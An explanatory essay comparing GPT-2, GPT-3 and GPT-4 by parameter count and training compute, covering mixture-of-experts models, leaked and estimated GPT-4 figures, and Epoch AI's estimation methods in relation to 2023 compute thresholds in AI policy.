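# From GPT-2 to GPT-4: Model Size, Training Compute and the Making of AI Policy, 2019 to 2023

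## The three models and the terms needed to compare them

GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 are language models, programs that read and write text. OpenAI, a San Francisco AI developer, announced them in February 2019, May 2020 and March 2023. GPT stands for "generative pre-trained transformer", and the transformer is a neural network design from 2017 that all three models use. OpenAI trained each model with far more computation than the one before, and each did things its predecessor did badly or could not do. By the end of 2023, a US executive order and a law agreed by the European Union both tied some of a developer's duties to the amount of computation used to train a model.

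### How a language model learns

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, uses a test in which the last word of a passage is missing. In one example, Alice is friends with Bob and goes to visit her friend ____. A good model gives "Bob" most of the probability and "Tuesday" almost none. To generate text, the program picks one of the likelier pieces, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the result.

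The pieces are tokens, which are words or parts of words. The word "friend" may be a single token, while a rare surname breaks into several. Three English words come to about four tokens on average, according to Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025). GPT-2 had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so each of its predictions was a list of 50,257 probabilities.

The model turns the text so far into that list using a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. The straight line y = ax + b has two parameters, a and b, and fitting it to points on a graph means changing them until the line runs close to the points. Training a language model is the same kind of fitting, with 1.5 billion parameters for GPT-2 and 175 billion for GPT-3. GPT-3's parameters take up about 700 gigabytes of disk space.

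Fitting needs a measure of error, which for language models is the loss. The loss for a single token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If that token was "Bob" and the model gave it a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11; at 0.5 it is 0.69; at 0.01 it is 4.61. The average loss over a long text measures how badly the model predicts it, so lower is better. Nobody has to label anything, because the text itself supplies the right answers. After each batch of text, an algorithm works out which direction of change in each parameter would have lowered the loss, and moves the parameter a little that way. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens in batches of 3.2 million, so its parameters were adjusted about 94,000 times.

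Researchers often convert the loss into perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain about the next word as if 20 words were equally likely. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, GPT-2 had a perplexity of 35.8 and GPT-3 had one of 20.5. The loss per word fell from 3.58 to 3.02, which looks small and gives little idea of what the change meant in practice.

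*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the GPT-2 paper by Radford, Wu and colleagues, argued that a program trained to predict words should learn other tasks too, because ordinary web pages contain incidental examples of them. For instance, someone quotes a French phrase and then gives the English for it. A model that can translate will predict the English better, so lowering the loss pushes the parameters towards translation. The researchers had filtered out non-English pages, leaving only about 10 megabytes of French in the training text. GPT-2 still translated French into English better than several systems that other researchers had built to translate without paired examples, though the best such system was far ahead of it.

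Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. One FLOP is a single multiplication or addition, such as 2.5 × 1.3. FLOP per second measures a chip's speed, and inference compute is the computation a finished model uses to answer people. Our World in Data estimates that a high-end graphics card running at full capacity for a year performs about 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. One such card would have needed about 285 years to train GPT-3 and, on the best public estimate, about 19,000 years to train GPT-4. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that, by December 2025, the largest data center could complete more than 20 such runs every month.

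Numbers that grow this fast are easier to compare in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. GPT-3 has about 115 times as many parameters as GPT-2, slightly more than two orders of magnitude. According to Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, training compute rose by nearly eight orders of magnitude, or close to a hundred-million-fold, between AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and GPT-4. Orders of magnitude also make rough figures usable, because an estimate that is wrong by half can still show which of two models took more computation if the gap between them is wide enough.

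### The releases, 2019 to 2023

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. Concerned about misuse, it first published only a small version, then released larger ones until the full model came out in November. GPT-2 was new in that one model attempted many tasks without being trained specifically for them, a setting that researchers call zero-shot. To get a summary of a news article, Radford and colleagues typed "TL;DR:" (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read") after it and let the model continue. The output looked like a summary, but by the usual scoring method it barely beat three sentences picked from the article at random. Radford and colleagues described the model's zero-shot performance as far from usable in practice. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) emphasized the fluency of the writing, which could stay coherent for a page or more. It also reported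 repetition, abrupt changes of topic and descriptions of impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

GPT-3 followed in May 2020 with nearly the same design, many more parameters and much more text. Its distinctive ability was few-shot learning. A user could put a handful of solved examples before a new problem, and the model would pick up the pattern without any change to its parameters. On the test with the missing last word, GPT-2 had scored 63 percent, and only with a filter, because it kept producing words that could sensibly continue the sentence but not end it. GPT-3 scored 76 percent without examples. Its score rose to 86 percent when Brown and colleagues put solved passages like the one about Alice and Bob before each question, because these indicated that the answer was always a single closing word.

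*Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021) summarizes a discussion that specialists held some months after GPT-3's release. Participants found it remarkable that GPT-3's abilities came merely from scaling up the model and its data, and several expected the trend to hold for much larger models.

Other developers were also building larger models, and were sometimes ahead of OpenAI. By August 2019, when OpenAI had still not published the full GPT-2, the chip designer NVIDIA had trained Megatron-LM, a model of the same type with 8.3 billion parameters. Microsoft's Turing-NLG reached 17 billion in February 2020. After GPT-3, the London laboratory DeepMind announced Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, in December 2021, and Google announced PaLM, with 540 billion, in April 2022. *Tracking large-scale AI models*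 (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) reports a search for every model of any kind trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, a threshold GPT-3 crossed in 2020. The search found 21 published in 2022 and 42 in 2023. Some version of this growth would probably have happened without OpenAI, but it is less clear that the public reaction would have.

OpenAI next changed how it trained its models rather than their size. A model that has only learned to continue text does not reliably do what people ask. When told to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 produced a list of similar requests, such as to explain gravity, relativity and the big bang. Those requests might plausibly follow such a line on a web page, but they do not answer it. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (January 2022) presented InstructGPT, which began to explain the moon landing when given the same request.

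The difference came from post-training, which is further training after the main run. Hired workers first wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The workers then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model to predict which answers people would prefer. Finally, it adjusted GPT-3 to produce answers that the second model scored highly, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The whole process took less than 2 percent of the computation and data of the original training. Yet the workers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the plain GPT-3 with 175 billion. OpenAI thought the procedure mostly unlocked abilities GPT-3 already had. If so, the result is better evidence of how much of the large model's ability had been hard to use than of how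 much the small model knew.

ChatGPT, released in November 2022, applied nearly the same method to conversation. OpenAI (2022) described it as a sibling of InstructGPT, built on a model from the GPT-3.5 series (the generation between GPT-3 and GPT-4) whose main training had finished early that year. The conversational format was new for users, who could ask a follow-up question or point out a mistake, which the model could then take into account. OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a research preview and made it free, and it was the model through which a mass public first used this technology.

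OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The model accepted images as well as text. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the example of a photograph of a smartphone with a bulky old monitor connector plugged into it. When asked what was funny about the photograph, GPT-4 explained the joke correctly. The most widely reported result came from a simulated bar exam, the test for American lawyers. OpenAI estimated that GPT-4's score of 298 out of 400 was in the top tenth of human test takers and that GPT-3.5's score of 213 was in the bottom tenth.

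Both models did poorly on some other tests in the same set. On Advanced Placement English Literature, an exam for American high school students, both got a 2 out of 5. On Codeforces, a site for competitive programming, both ranked below the fifth percentile of human competitors. OpenAI also had people compare the two models' answers to 5,214 real user requests without telling them which model wrote which. They preferred GPT-4's answers on 70 percent of the requests. OpenAI conceded on its launch page that the difference "can be subtle" in casual conversation and that it showed once a task became complex enough.

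### The figures side by side

The table covers GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4. It leaves out InstructGPT and ChatGPT because they are post-trained versions of existing models, and most of their training compute went into training those models. "Disclosed" means that OpenAI published the figure, "estimated" means that outsiders worked it out, and "leaked" means that it comes from unofficial reports OpenAI has not confirmed. The dates are all public.

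| Model | Date | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019; largest version November 2019 | 1.5 billion (disclosed) | about 4 billion (estimated) | below 10²³ (estimated) |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion (disclosed) | 300 billion (disclosed) | 3.14 × 10²³ (disclosed) |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | not disclosed | about 13 trillion (leaked) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ (estimated) |

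The GPT-3 row is more reliable than the rows for GPT-2 and GPT-4. For GPT-2, OpenAI said only that the training text came to 40 gigabytes. The estimate of 4 billion tokens, which Our World in Data equates with 3 billion words, would mean about 13 characters per word, roughly twice the English average. A count closer to 9 billion tokens fits the disclosed size better. Even that would be the size of the collection, which can differ from the amount of text processed in training because developers often run the same text through a model more than once. GPT-3's training, for example, went through its copy of Wikipedia 3.4 times but covered less than half of its largest source, a filtered crawl of the web.

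OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's size, training data or compute, and outside figures vary considerably in quality. Our World in Data states the 13 trillion tokens as fact, but Epoch AI, in its table *Compute-intensive models*, traces the number to second-hand online reports, including one by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, and labels it speculative. The compute estimate is better supported, because Epoch derived it from the hardware and the length of the training run. Its 90 percent interval is still wide, running from 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵, a factor of more than five. Even the low end is about 26 times the figure for GPT-3, so there is little doubt about the direction or rough scale of the increase.

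The meaning of the increase is less certain. The models improved at many tasks as size and compute grew. But after a little post-training, people preferred a small model to one more than a hundred times its size, and on some exams GPT-4 did no better than the model before it. What does the growth show about capability, and where are size and compute misleading measures of it? A second question is how far public impressions of the models shaped the policy of 2023, including the decision to write an amount of computation into law. Few legislators or voters had looked at a loss curve. What they had seen was a text generator that its maker held back for fear of misuse, a chatbot that anyone could try, and a headline about the bar exam.

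## Parameter count: what it measures and where it misleads

Anyone who knows the dimensions of a transformer can work out its parameter count on a pocket calculator. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, and the length of that list is the model's width. The list passes through a stack of layers, each of which transforms the numbers. GPT-2 has 48 layers and a width of 1,600. For models of this design, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give this approximate count:

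parameters ≈ 12 × layers × width²

The 12 comes from adding up the parameters in a layer's two parts. A grid of parameters that turns 1,600 numbers into 1,600 others needs one parameter for each pairing of an input with an output, so it has 1,600², or 2.56 million. The attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, has four such grids. The feed-forward part, which comes next and works on each token separately, expands the 1,600 numbers to 6,400 and then reduces them to 1,600 again. Each of those two steps takes 4 × width² parameters, so together they add 8 × width² to attention's 4 × width², for a total of 12 × width².

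The formula leaves out the embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into lists of numbers. One table has a row for every token in the vocabulary. Another has a row for every position in the text the model can read at once, which is 1,024 positions for GPT-2 and 2,048 for GPT-3.

| | GPT-2 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 48 | 96 |
| Width | 1,600 | 12,288 |
| 12 × layers × width² | 1.475 billion | 173.9 billion |
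| Token embeddings (50,257 × width) | 0.080 billion | 0.618 billion |
| Position embeddings | 0.002 billion | 0.025 billion |
| Total | 1.557 billion | 174.6 billion |

These totals match the published sizes of 1.5 billion and 175 billion, give or take rounding. Most of the growth came from width. OpenAI only doubled the number of layers but made the model 7.7 times as wide, which multiplies the parameter count by 7.7 squared, or 59.

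The same calculation shows that OpenAI got the sizes of the two smallest GPT-2 models wrong. The smallest has 12 layers and a width of 768, which comes to 85 million parameters plus 39 million for embeddings, or 124 million. OpenAI first published 117 million, and it gave 345 million for the next size up instead of 355 million. It later corrected both figures and said only that there had been an error. Counting the vocabulary nearly 10,000 tokens short would leave out about the same number of parameters, so the error was probably in the embeddings.

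Researchers still disagree about whether to count embeddings, which make up almost a third of the parameters in the smallest GPT-2 but less than half a percent of those in GPT-3. Kaplan and colleagues left them out because models with different numbers of layers then fell on a single trend line. DeepMind usually included them in the scaling laws it published with its Chinchilla model. *Predictable Scale* (2025) reports fits made both ways. The two fits gave similar predictions near the model sizes used for fitting, but the one without embeddings was better at predicting a much larger model, with 25.1 billion parameters.

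Parameter count is a good summary of models of this design, even though they can differ in many dimensions. When Kaplan and colleagues held the count fixed and varied the shape, the loss varied by only a few percent. Their model with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3 percent of the loss of a model with GPT-2's 48 layers and width of 1,600.

### Total and active parameters

GPT-2 and GPT-3 are dense models, meaning that every token passes through all of the layers' parameters. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so GPT-3 performs roughly 350 billion operations for every token it reads or writes. Doubling the size of a dense model doubles that work. *DeepSpeed-MoE* (2022) reports that language models had grown about tenfold a year, and that the largest dense model at the start of 2022, the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG, had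 taken three months to train on more than 2,000 high-end chips. The paper judged it no longer feasible to improve quality simply by building bigger dense models.

A mixture of experts allows a model to have more parameters without doing more work per token. The designer replaces the feed-forward part of some or all layers with many separate copies, called experts, and adds a small router. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, describe a simple version built at Google. The router computes a score hᵢ for each expert i from the token's list of numbers, and converts the scores into probabilities:

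pᵢ = exp(hᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(hⱼ)

The token goes to the expert with the highest probability, and the layer multiplies that expert's output by the probability. Because the probability affects the output, training can adjust the router along with the rest of the model. An extra term in the loss penalizes uneven traffic, which would otherwise leave some experts overloaded and others idle. Any specialization among the experts develops during training, as nobody assigns them subjects such as law or chemistry.

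The largest model that Fedus and colleagues built, Switch-C, has 1.57 trillion parameters, nine times as many as GPT-3. Nearly all of them are in its experts, which are all the same size. Each expert has 2 × 2,080 × 6,144 parameters, or about 25.6 million, and there are 2,048 experts in each of 30 layers, 15 for reading the input and 15 for writing the output. A token uses only one expert per layer, so its active parameters, the ones that process it, number about 1.5 billion, close to the size of GPT-2. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, put Switch-C's training compute at 8.22 × 10²² FLOP, about a quarter of GPT-3's.

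Switch-C's parameter count was a poor guide to its strength, even against a closely related model. Switch-XXL has a quarter as many parameters but performs about seven times as much arithmetic on each passage. The two were about equally good at filling in missing text, but Fedus and colleagues report that Switch-XXL scored 89.6 on SQuAD, a test of reading comprehension, and Switch-C scored 87.7. They had set out to show that adding parameters can help even when the work per token stays fixed, and Switch-C did fill in missing text better than T5-XXL, a dense Google model with 11 billion parameters, while doing about a seventh of the arithmetic.

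There is no like-for-like test of Switch-C against GPT-3. Du, Huang and colleagues (2021) point out in *GLaM* that Switch-C was tested mainly after further training on each task, while GPT-3 was tested without it. Artetxe, Bhosale and colleagues (2021) at Meta came much closer to a fair comparison in *Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts*. They trained a 1.1-trillion-parameter mixture of experts that generates text the way GPT-3 does, used the same number of training tokens, and tested it on six of the tasks used to test GPT-3. It averaged 75.0 percent to GPT-3's 76.9. On the three tasks where the researchers also put solved examples before the questions, it scored 70.1 with those examples, compared with 76.9 for GPT-3 and 71.8 for Meta's own dense model with 13 billion parameters.

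The result was respectable for a model trained with about one-nineteenth of GPT-3's compute, by the researchers' estimate. But anyone who expected its 1.1 trillion parameters to beat GPT-3's 175 billion would have been badly disappointed.

Google's GLaM did beat GPT-3. It has 1.2 trillion parameters, almost the same total as the Meta model, and its routers send each token to two of the 64 experts in a layer, so 96.6 billion parameters are active per token. Du and colleagues report that GLaM averaged 62.7 across 29 tests without solved examples, compared with 56.9 for GPT-3. With a few solved examples, GLaM averaged 68.1 and GPT-3 averaged 65.2.

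| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Average score compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 175 billion | |
| Switch-C | 1.57 trillion | 1.5 billion | no like-for-like test |
| Meta's mixture of experts | 1.1 trillion | about 9 billion (calculated) | lower |
| GLaM | 1.2 trillion | 96.6 billion | higher |

The active count explains the gap between GLaM and the Meta model much better than the total does. It isn't a full explanation, because GLaM also beat GPT-3 with little more than half as many active parameters. Du and colleagues had changed other things besides the number of experts, including details of the layers and the selection of training text, and they found that text quality mattered even at this scale. The total still matters for memory, because the router may send the next token to any expert, so the operator has to keep all of them loaded.

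### GPT-4's undisclosed size

Brown and colleagues published the number of layers, width, batch size and learning rate for eight versions of GPT-3. For GPT-4, OpenAI confirmed only that it is a "Transformer-style model", trained to predict the next token on public and licensed data and then post-trained with human feedback. OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". It said it planned to give more details to outsiders who could advise it on weighing those concerns against the scientific value of openness.

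The best-known figures come from Patel and Wong's *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (2023), which SemiAnalysis published on 10 July 2023. They dismissed the safety explanation and argued that OpenAI was keeping quiet because competitors could copy what it had built. They cited "many sources" but named none in the article's free opening. That opening described GPT-4 as a sparse model (one that uses only some of its parameters for each token) with more than 1 trillion parameters. The details were paywalled, but someone soon posted them online. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023), they put GPT-4 at about 1.8 trillion parameters in 120 layers, with 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, two of which process each token.

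These numbers are at least consistent with each other. Sixteen experts of 111 billion parameters each total 1.78 trillion. Two experts total 222 billion, so the widely repeated figure of about 280 billion active parameters requires another 58 billion that are used for every token, such as those in the attention layers. Adding these brings the total to 1.83 trillion, which still rounds to 1.8 trillion.

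An earlier rumor gave a similar total with a different structure. In June 2023 George Hotz, the founder of a self-driving company, described GPT-4 as eight experts of 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in total. Soumith Chintala, one of the creators of the programming library PyTorch, replied that he might have heard the same and that such information was "passed around". The totals may be similar because several people had good access to the information, or because people were repeating the same number. OpenAI made no statement about the rumor when The Decoder reported it, and no confirmation of the size is known.

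Patel and Wong also offered an argument that readers could check. To generate a token, a dense model's chips have to read every parameter from memory. At two bytes each, a trillion parameters fill 2 terabytes, and the chips would have to read them all about 33 times a second to keep up with a fast human reader. Patel and Wong calculated that a server with eight of NVIDIA's newest chips could not read them that fast. OpenAI was serving GPT-4 at reading speed on the previous generation of chips, for 6 cents per 1,000 tokens. That is decent evidence that, if GPT-4 has more than a trillion parameters, it is sparse. It is much weaker evidence that GPT-4 has more than a trillion parameters, since a dense model with a few hundred billion could also have run at that speed.

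If the leak is right, GPT-4 has ten times as many parameters as GPT-3 by the total count and 1.6 times as many by the active count, and a journalist could defend reporting either figure. Both counts are far below the 100 trillion parameters of a popular rumor. Training compute rose about 67-fold, on the best estimate. Most of that increase would have come from training on far more text, which no parameter count measures.

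### Smaller models after GPT-4

From GPT-2 to GPT-4, the leading models kept getting bigger by some count of parameters, but that growth then stopped. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, written for Epoch AI, Erdil (2024) argues that the best models of late 2024 had roughly a tenth as many parameters as GPT-4.

Part of the evidence comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and count. Two of the best at the time were Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Llama 3.3, with 70 billion. Both are dense, and both outscored the original GPT-4 on an index that combines many benchmarks. This part of the case doesn't depend on the leak, because GPT-3's size is public. Llama 3.3 has less than half as many parameters as GPT-3, yet it outscored GPT-3's successor, GPT-4.

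For closed models Erdil had to infer size from price and speed, because a smaller model costs less to run and produces tokens faster.

| Model | Price per million output tokens | Output speed (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | $60 | not given |
| GPT-4 Turbo | $30 | up to about 55 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024 version) | $10 | 100 to 150 |

Erdil fed these figures into a model of what it costs to run GPT-4, and scaled-down versions of it, on rented chips at $3 an hour. The best match for GPT-4o was about an eighth of GPT-4's size, or around 200 billion parameters, though Erdil warned that this could easily be off by a factor of two. The estimate for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about 400 billion, was even less certain, and Erdil called it a guess. Both estimates depend on assumptions about how much the companies charge above cost. They also start from the leaked figure of 1.8 trillion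 parameters for GPT-4, so an error in that figure would carry through. GPT-4o still seems to be smaller than GPT-4, because a sixfold price cut together with a large rise in speed would be hard to explain if they were the same size.

Erdil's main explanation is commercial. Until early 2023, developers picked the size that gave the most capability for a given amount of training compute. Once ChatGPT and GPT-4 had attracted huge numbers of users, the cost of answering them mattered as much, so it made sense to train a smaller model on more text than the training budget alone would justify. Patel and Wong had given the same advice in July 2023. Developers also learned to use a large model to help train a small one, a technique called distillation. Erdil thinks OpenAI and Anthropic probably made GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet this way. Developers had already concluded from the Chinchilla research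 that earlier models were too large for the amount of text used to train them. Reasoning models gave them another reason to keep models small, because users have to wait while the model writes out a long chain of reasoning before answering.

All of these estimates describe models from 2024, and Erdil did not expect models to keep shrinking. Developers could switch to Chinchilla's recommendations only once, and there are probably limits to what a very small model can do. Erdil gave an 80 percent chance that most next-generation models, expected in the first half of 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4. Unless developers disclose the sizes, outsiders can check that forecast only against similar estimates.

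### Which comparisons the count supports

Parameter count is a fair way to compare dense models of similar design that developers trained on similar text at about the same time. The GPT-3 family is the cleanest example, because Brown and colleagues trained every version on the same number of tokens. On the six tests that Artetxe and colleagues later reused, the average score when the models were given no solved examples rose from 53.3 percent at 125 million parameters to 65.5 at 1.3 billion and 76.9 at 175 billion. But a larger dense model does more computation on each token, so training compute rose along with parameter count, and the scores don't show how much each contributed.

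GPT-2 and GPT-3 meet most of these conditions. They appeared 15 months apart, and according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), they share a design except for the pattern in which attention links tokens. But GPT-3 was trained on much more text. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* gives 40 gigabytes for GPT-2 and 570 for GPT-3, so "a hundred times bigger" is correct about the models' size but leaves out part of the reason GPT-3 was better.

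The comparison between GPT-3 and GPT-4 meets none of the conditions, as far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell. The models came out almost three years apart, and GPT-4 was probably a mixture of experts trained on some forty times as many tokens. Unlike the original GPT-3, it had also been through post-training. InstructGPT had shown that post-training can matter more to users than size does. Even a confirmed parameter count for GPT-4 would be of little use in judging how much more capable it was than GPT-3.

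## Training compute: how it is estimated and how fast it grew

Training compute avoids some of the problems with parameter counts. It reflects the amount of training text as well as the size of the model, and it lets dense and mixture-of-experts models be compared on the same basis because it includes only the arithmetic performed. Anyone can reproduce the figure for GPT-3 by multiplication. For GPT-2, one of the numbers needed for that calculation is missing, and for GPT-4, outsiders have had to rely on leaks.

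### Six operations per parameter per token

When a dense model processes or generates a token, it multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the product to a running total, which takes two operations per parameter.

Training adds a backward pass, in which the computer starts from the loss and works back through the layers. When it reaches the running total that w contributed to, it already has a number, g, for how much the loss would change if that total rose slightly. It then needs two products. The product g × x gives the effect of w on the loss, and so the direction in which to adjust w. The product g × w gives the effect of x on the loss, which the computer needs in order to adjust the parameters in earlier layers that produced x. Each product also has to be added to a sum, so the backward pass takes four operations. With the two from the forward pass, that makes six:

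training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Kaplan and colleagues set out this rule in 2020, and Brown and colleagues applied it to GPT-3 in an appendix, using an exact count of 174.6 billion parameters:

6 × 174.6 × 10⁹ × 300 × 10⁹ = 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP

Using the rounded figure of 175 billion parameters for GPT-3 gives 3.15 × 10²³ operations. Papers from those years often use a larger unit, the petaflop/s-day, which is 10¹⁵ operations a second for one day. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days.

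The rule leaves out the comparisons between a token and the tokens before it in the attention part of each layer, because they involve no parameters. Kaplan and colleagues put these at 2 × layers × context length × width operations per token in the forward pass. For GPT-3 that comes to 4.8 billion operations, against 349 billion for the parameters, so the rule omits a little over 1 percent. For GPT-2 it omits about 5 percent. Updating the parameters adds almost nothing, since it happens once per batch rather than once per token.

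The choice of inputs to the formula matters more. A token counts each time the model trains on it, so text used twice counts twice. Only the parameters active for each token count. T5-11B, an 11-billion-parameter Google model, uses one half of its parameters to read the input and the other half to write the output, so Brown and colleagues counted only half of them for each token. Training it on 1 trillion tokens therefore took 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, about a tenth of GPT-3's total.

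By convention, training compute figures cover only the run that produced the released model. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that experiments, failed attempts and other development work bring the total to between 1.2 and 4 times the final run. GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, even though its training run took less, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*.

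### How many times did GPT-2 read its text?

Radford and colleagues did not report how long they trained GPT-2, so estimating its compute requires both the number of tokens in one pass over the text and the number of passes.

Kaplan and colleagues used an enlarged version of GPT-2's training collection, split into tokens in the same way, and its 96 gigabytes made 22.9 billion tokens. At that ratio, one pass through GPT-2's 40 gigabytes would be about 9.5 billion tokens.

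The number of passes is much harder. Komatsuzaki (2019), in *One Epoch Is All You Need*, written four months after OpenAI announced GPT-2, lists it as "Not reported (20 or 100)". Thomas (2026), in *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?*, arrived at about 42 from details in another report, and warned that the numbers were shaky. With 1.5 billion parameters and 9.5 billion tokens per pass, the rule gives the following:

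| Passes over the text | Tokens processed | Training compute (FLOP) | GPT-3's compute as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 190 billion | 1.7 × 10²¹ | 184 |
| 42 | 400 billion | 3.6 × 10²¹ | 87 |
| 100 | 950 billion | 8.6 × 10²¹ | 37 |

Commonly used estimates of GPT-2's training compute range from about 2 × 10²¹ to 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, which would mean between 23 and 47 passes through the training data. That range seems sensible, though nothing OpenAI has published rules out 100 passes. Radford and colleagues reported that the model's predictions on text kept out of training were still improving with more training time, so a long run would have been worthwhile.

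Repetition also means that GPT-2 probably got less out of each operation than GPT-3 did. Compute estimates don't reflect this, because they count the fortieth pass over a text the same as the first. Komatsuzaki tested the effect of repetition with a model of 45 million parameters. One copy went through the same 45 million tokens ten times, and another went through 450 million tokens once. The copy trained on fresh text needed only 20,000 steps to match the best loss the other reached in 65,000. The experiment was tiny, and nobody knows how well the ratio carries over to GPT-2, which was about thirty times larger.

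### GPT-4 from its hardware

Without a parameter count or a token count from the developer, the alternative is to estimate how much work the chips did:

training compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed of a chip × share of peak speed achieved

For GPT-4, *Compute-intensive models* lists 25,000 of NVIDIA's A100 chips, and Lee gives a training time of 90 to 100 days. An A100 can perform at most 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on the 16-bit numbers normally used in training. Unofficial reports put the share achieved at about a third. Taking 95 days, or 8.2 million seconds:

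25,000 × 8.2 × 10⁶ × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ × 0.33 = 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The last factor is the easiest to get wrong. Chips spend much of a large training run waiting for data from their own memory or from other chips. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents how the group fills in its database, gives 30 to 50 percent of peak speed as typical for large runs. At 50 percent, GPT-4's total would be 3.2 × 10²⁵.

A second estimate uses the leaked description of the model, which gives 280 billion active parameters and 13 trillion training tokens. By the rule of six, training took 6 × 280 × 10⁹ × 13 × 10¹² = 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, within 5 percent of the hardware estimate.

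The calculation from chips and days and the calculation from parameters and tokens both rely on the same SemiAnalysis leak, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The numbers would agree if the leak's source had a real document from OpenAI, but they would also agree if somebody had guessed the total and worked out a plausible model to fit it. The match does show that the leaked figures are consistent with one another, which is some evidence for them, since a carelessly invented set would probably have failed the test.

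Inflection, an AI start-up, said it trained Inflection-2.5 with 40 percent of GPT-4's compute. As Epoch AI points out, 40 percent of 2.1 × 10²⁵ is 8.4 × 10²⁴, which is less than the 1.0 × 10²⁵ Inflection reported for the earlier and weaker Inflection-2. If the newer model took at least as much compute as the older one, GPT-4 took at least 2.5 × 10²⁵. That is close enough to the leak to be reassuring, but Inflection may have got its figure for GPT-4 from the same reports as everyone else.

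### Confidence grades and estimates from test scores

Epoch AI grades the entries in its database by how far off they might be. Each grade states a factor, and Epoch aims for a 90 percent chance that the true value is within that factor of the recorded one, in either direction.

| Grade | Stated factor | Typical basis |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 | The developer published the figure, or nearly everything needed to calculate it |
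| Likely | 10 | Some important detail is ambiguous |
| Speculative | 31 | Plausible ranges for unreported details such as chips and training time |

*Estimation* gives GPT-4 as its example of a speculative entry. Taken literally, that grade's factor of 31 would allow anything from 6.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about twice GPT-3's total, to 6.5 × 10²⁶. Yet the same database gives a 90 percent interval for GPT-4's compute that spans a factor of little more than five. The two ranges differ partly because a grade covers the least certain of three entries (compute, parameters and dataset size), and GPT-4's dataset size is very uncertain. The narrow interval is the better guide if the reports about the hardware are roughly right, but doubts about them would justify a range closer to the wide one.

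When a developer has published enough detail, Epoch AI prefers counting operations to estimating from hardware, because counting avoids guessing how busy the chips were. Estimates can still differ, even when a model's size is public. For RoBERTa-Large, a Facebook language model from 2019, Brown and colleagues calculated 4.3 × 10²¹ FLOP from its parameters and tokens, while Epoch lists 8.5 × 10²¹, about twice as much.

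For many models released after GPT-4, outsiders know neither the size nor the hardware, so Epoch estimates their training compute from benchmark scores. It collects models with known training compute and, for each benchmark, fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute. It then finds the compute that matches the unknown model's score on each curve and takes the median across benchmarks. The estimates for GPT-4 Turbo (2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP) and GPT-4o (3.8 × 10²⁵) come from this method.

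Epoch tested the method of estimating a model's training compute from its scores by withholding the known compute of some models and comparing it with the estimates. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 percent interval of 1.1 to 5.0.

| Model | Known compute (FLOP) | Estimate from test scores |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ |
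| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ |

The method assumes that the unknown model turns compute into test scores about as efficiently as the models on the curve. If a developer's better techniques produce higher scores from the same compute, the method overestimates the compute used. This may have happened with DeepSeek-V2, and an error of that size could put a model on the wrong side of the European Union's legal threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The estimates also can't show that more compute raises test scores, because Epoch assumed that relationship to produce them, and it tells researchers to leave them out of such studies. Epoch does not use the method on reasoning models, whose scores depend partly on how much computation they use while answering.

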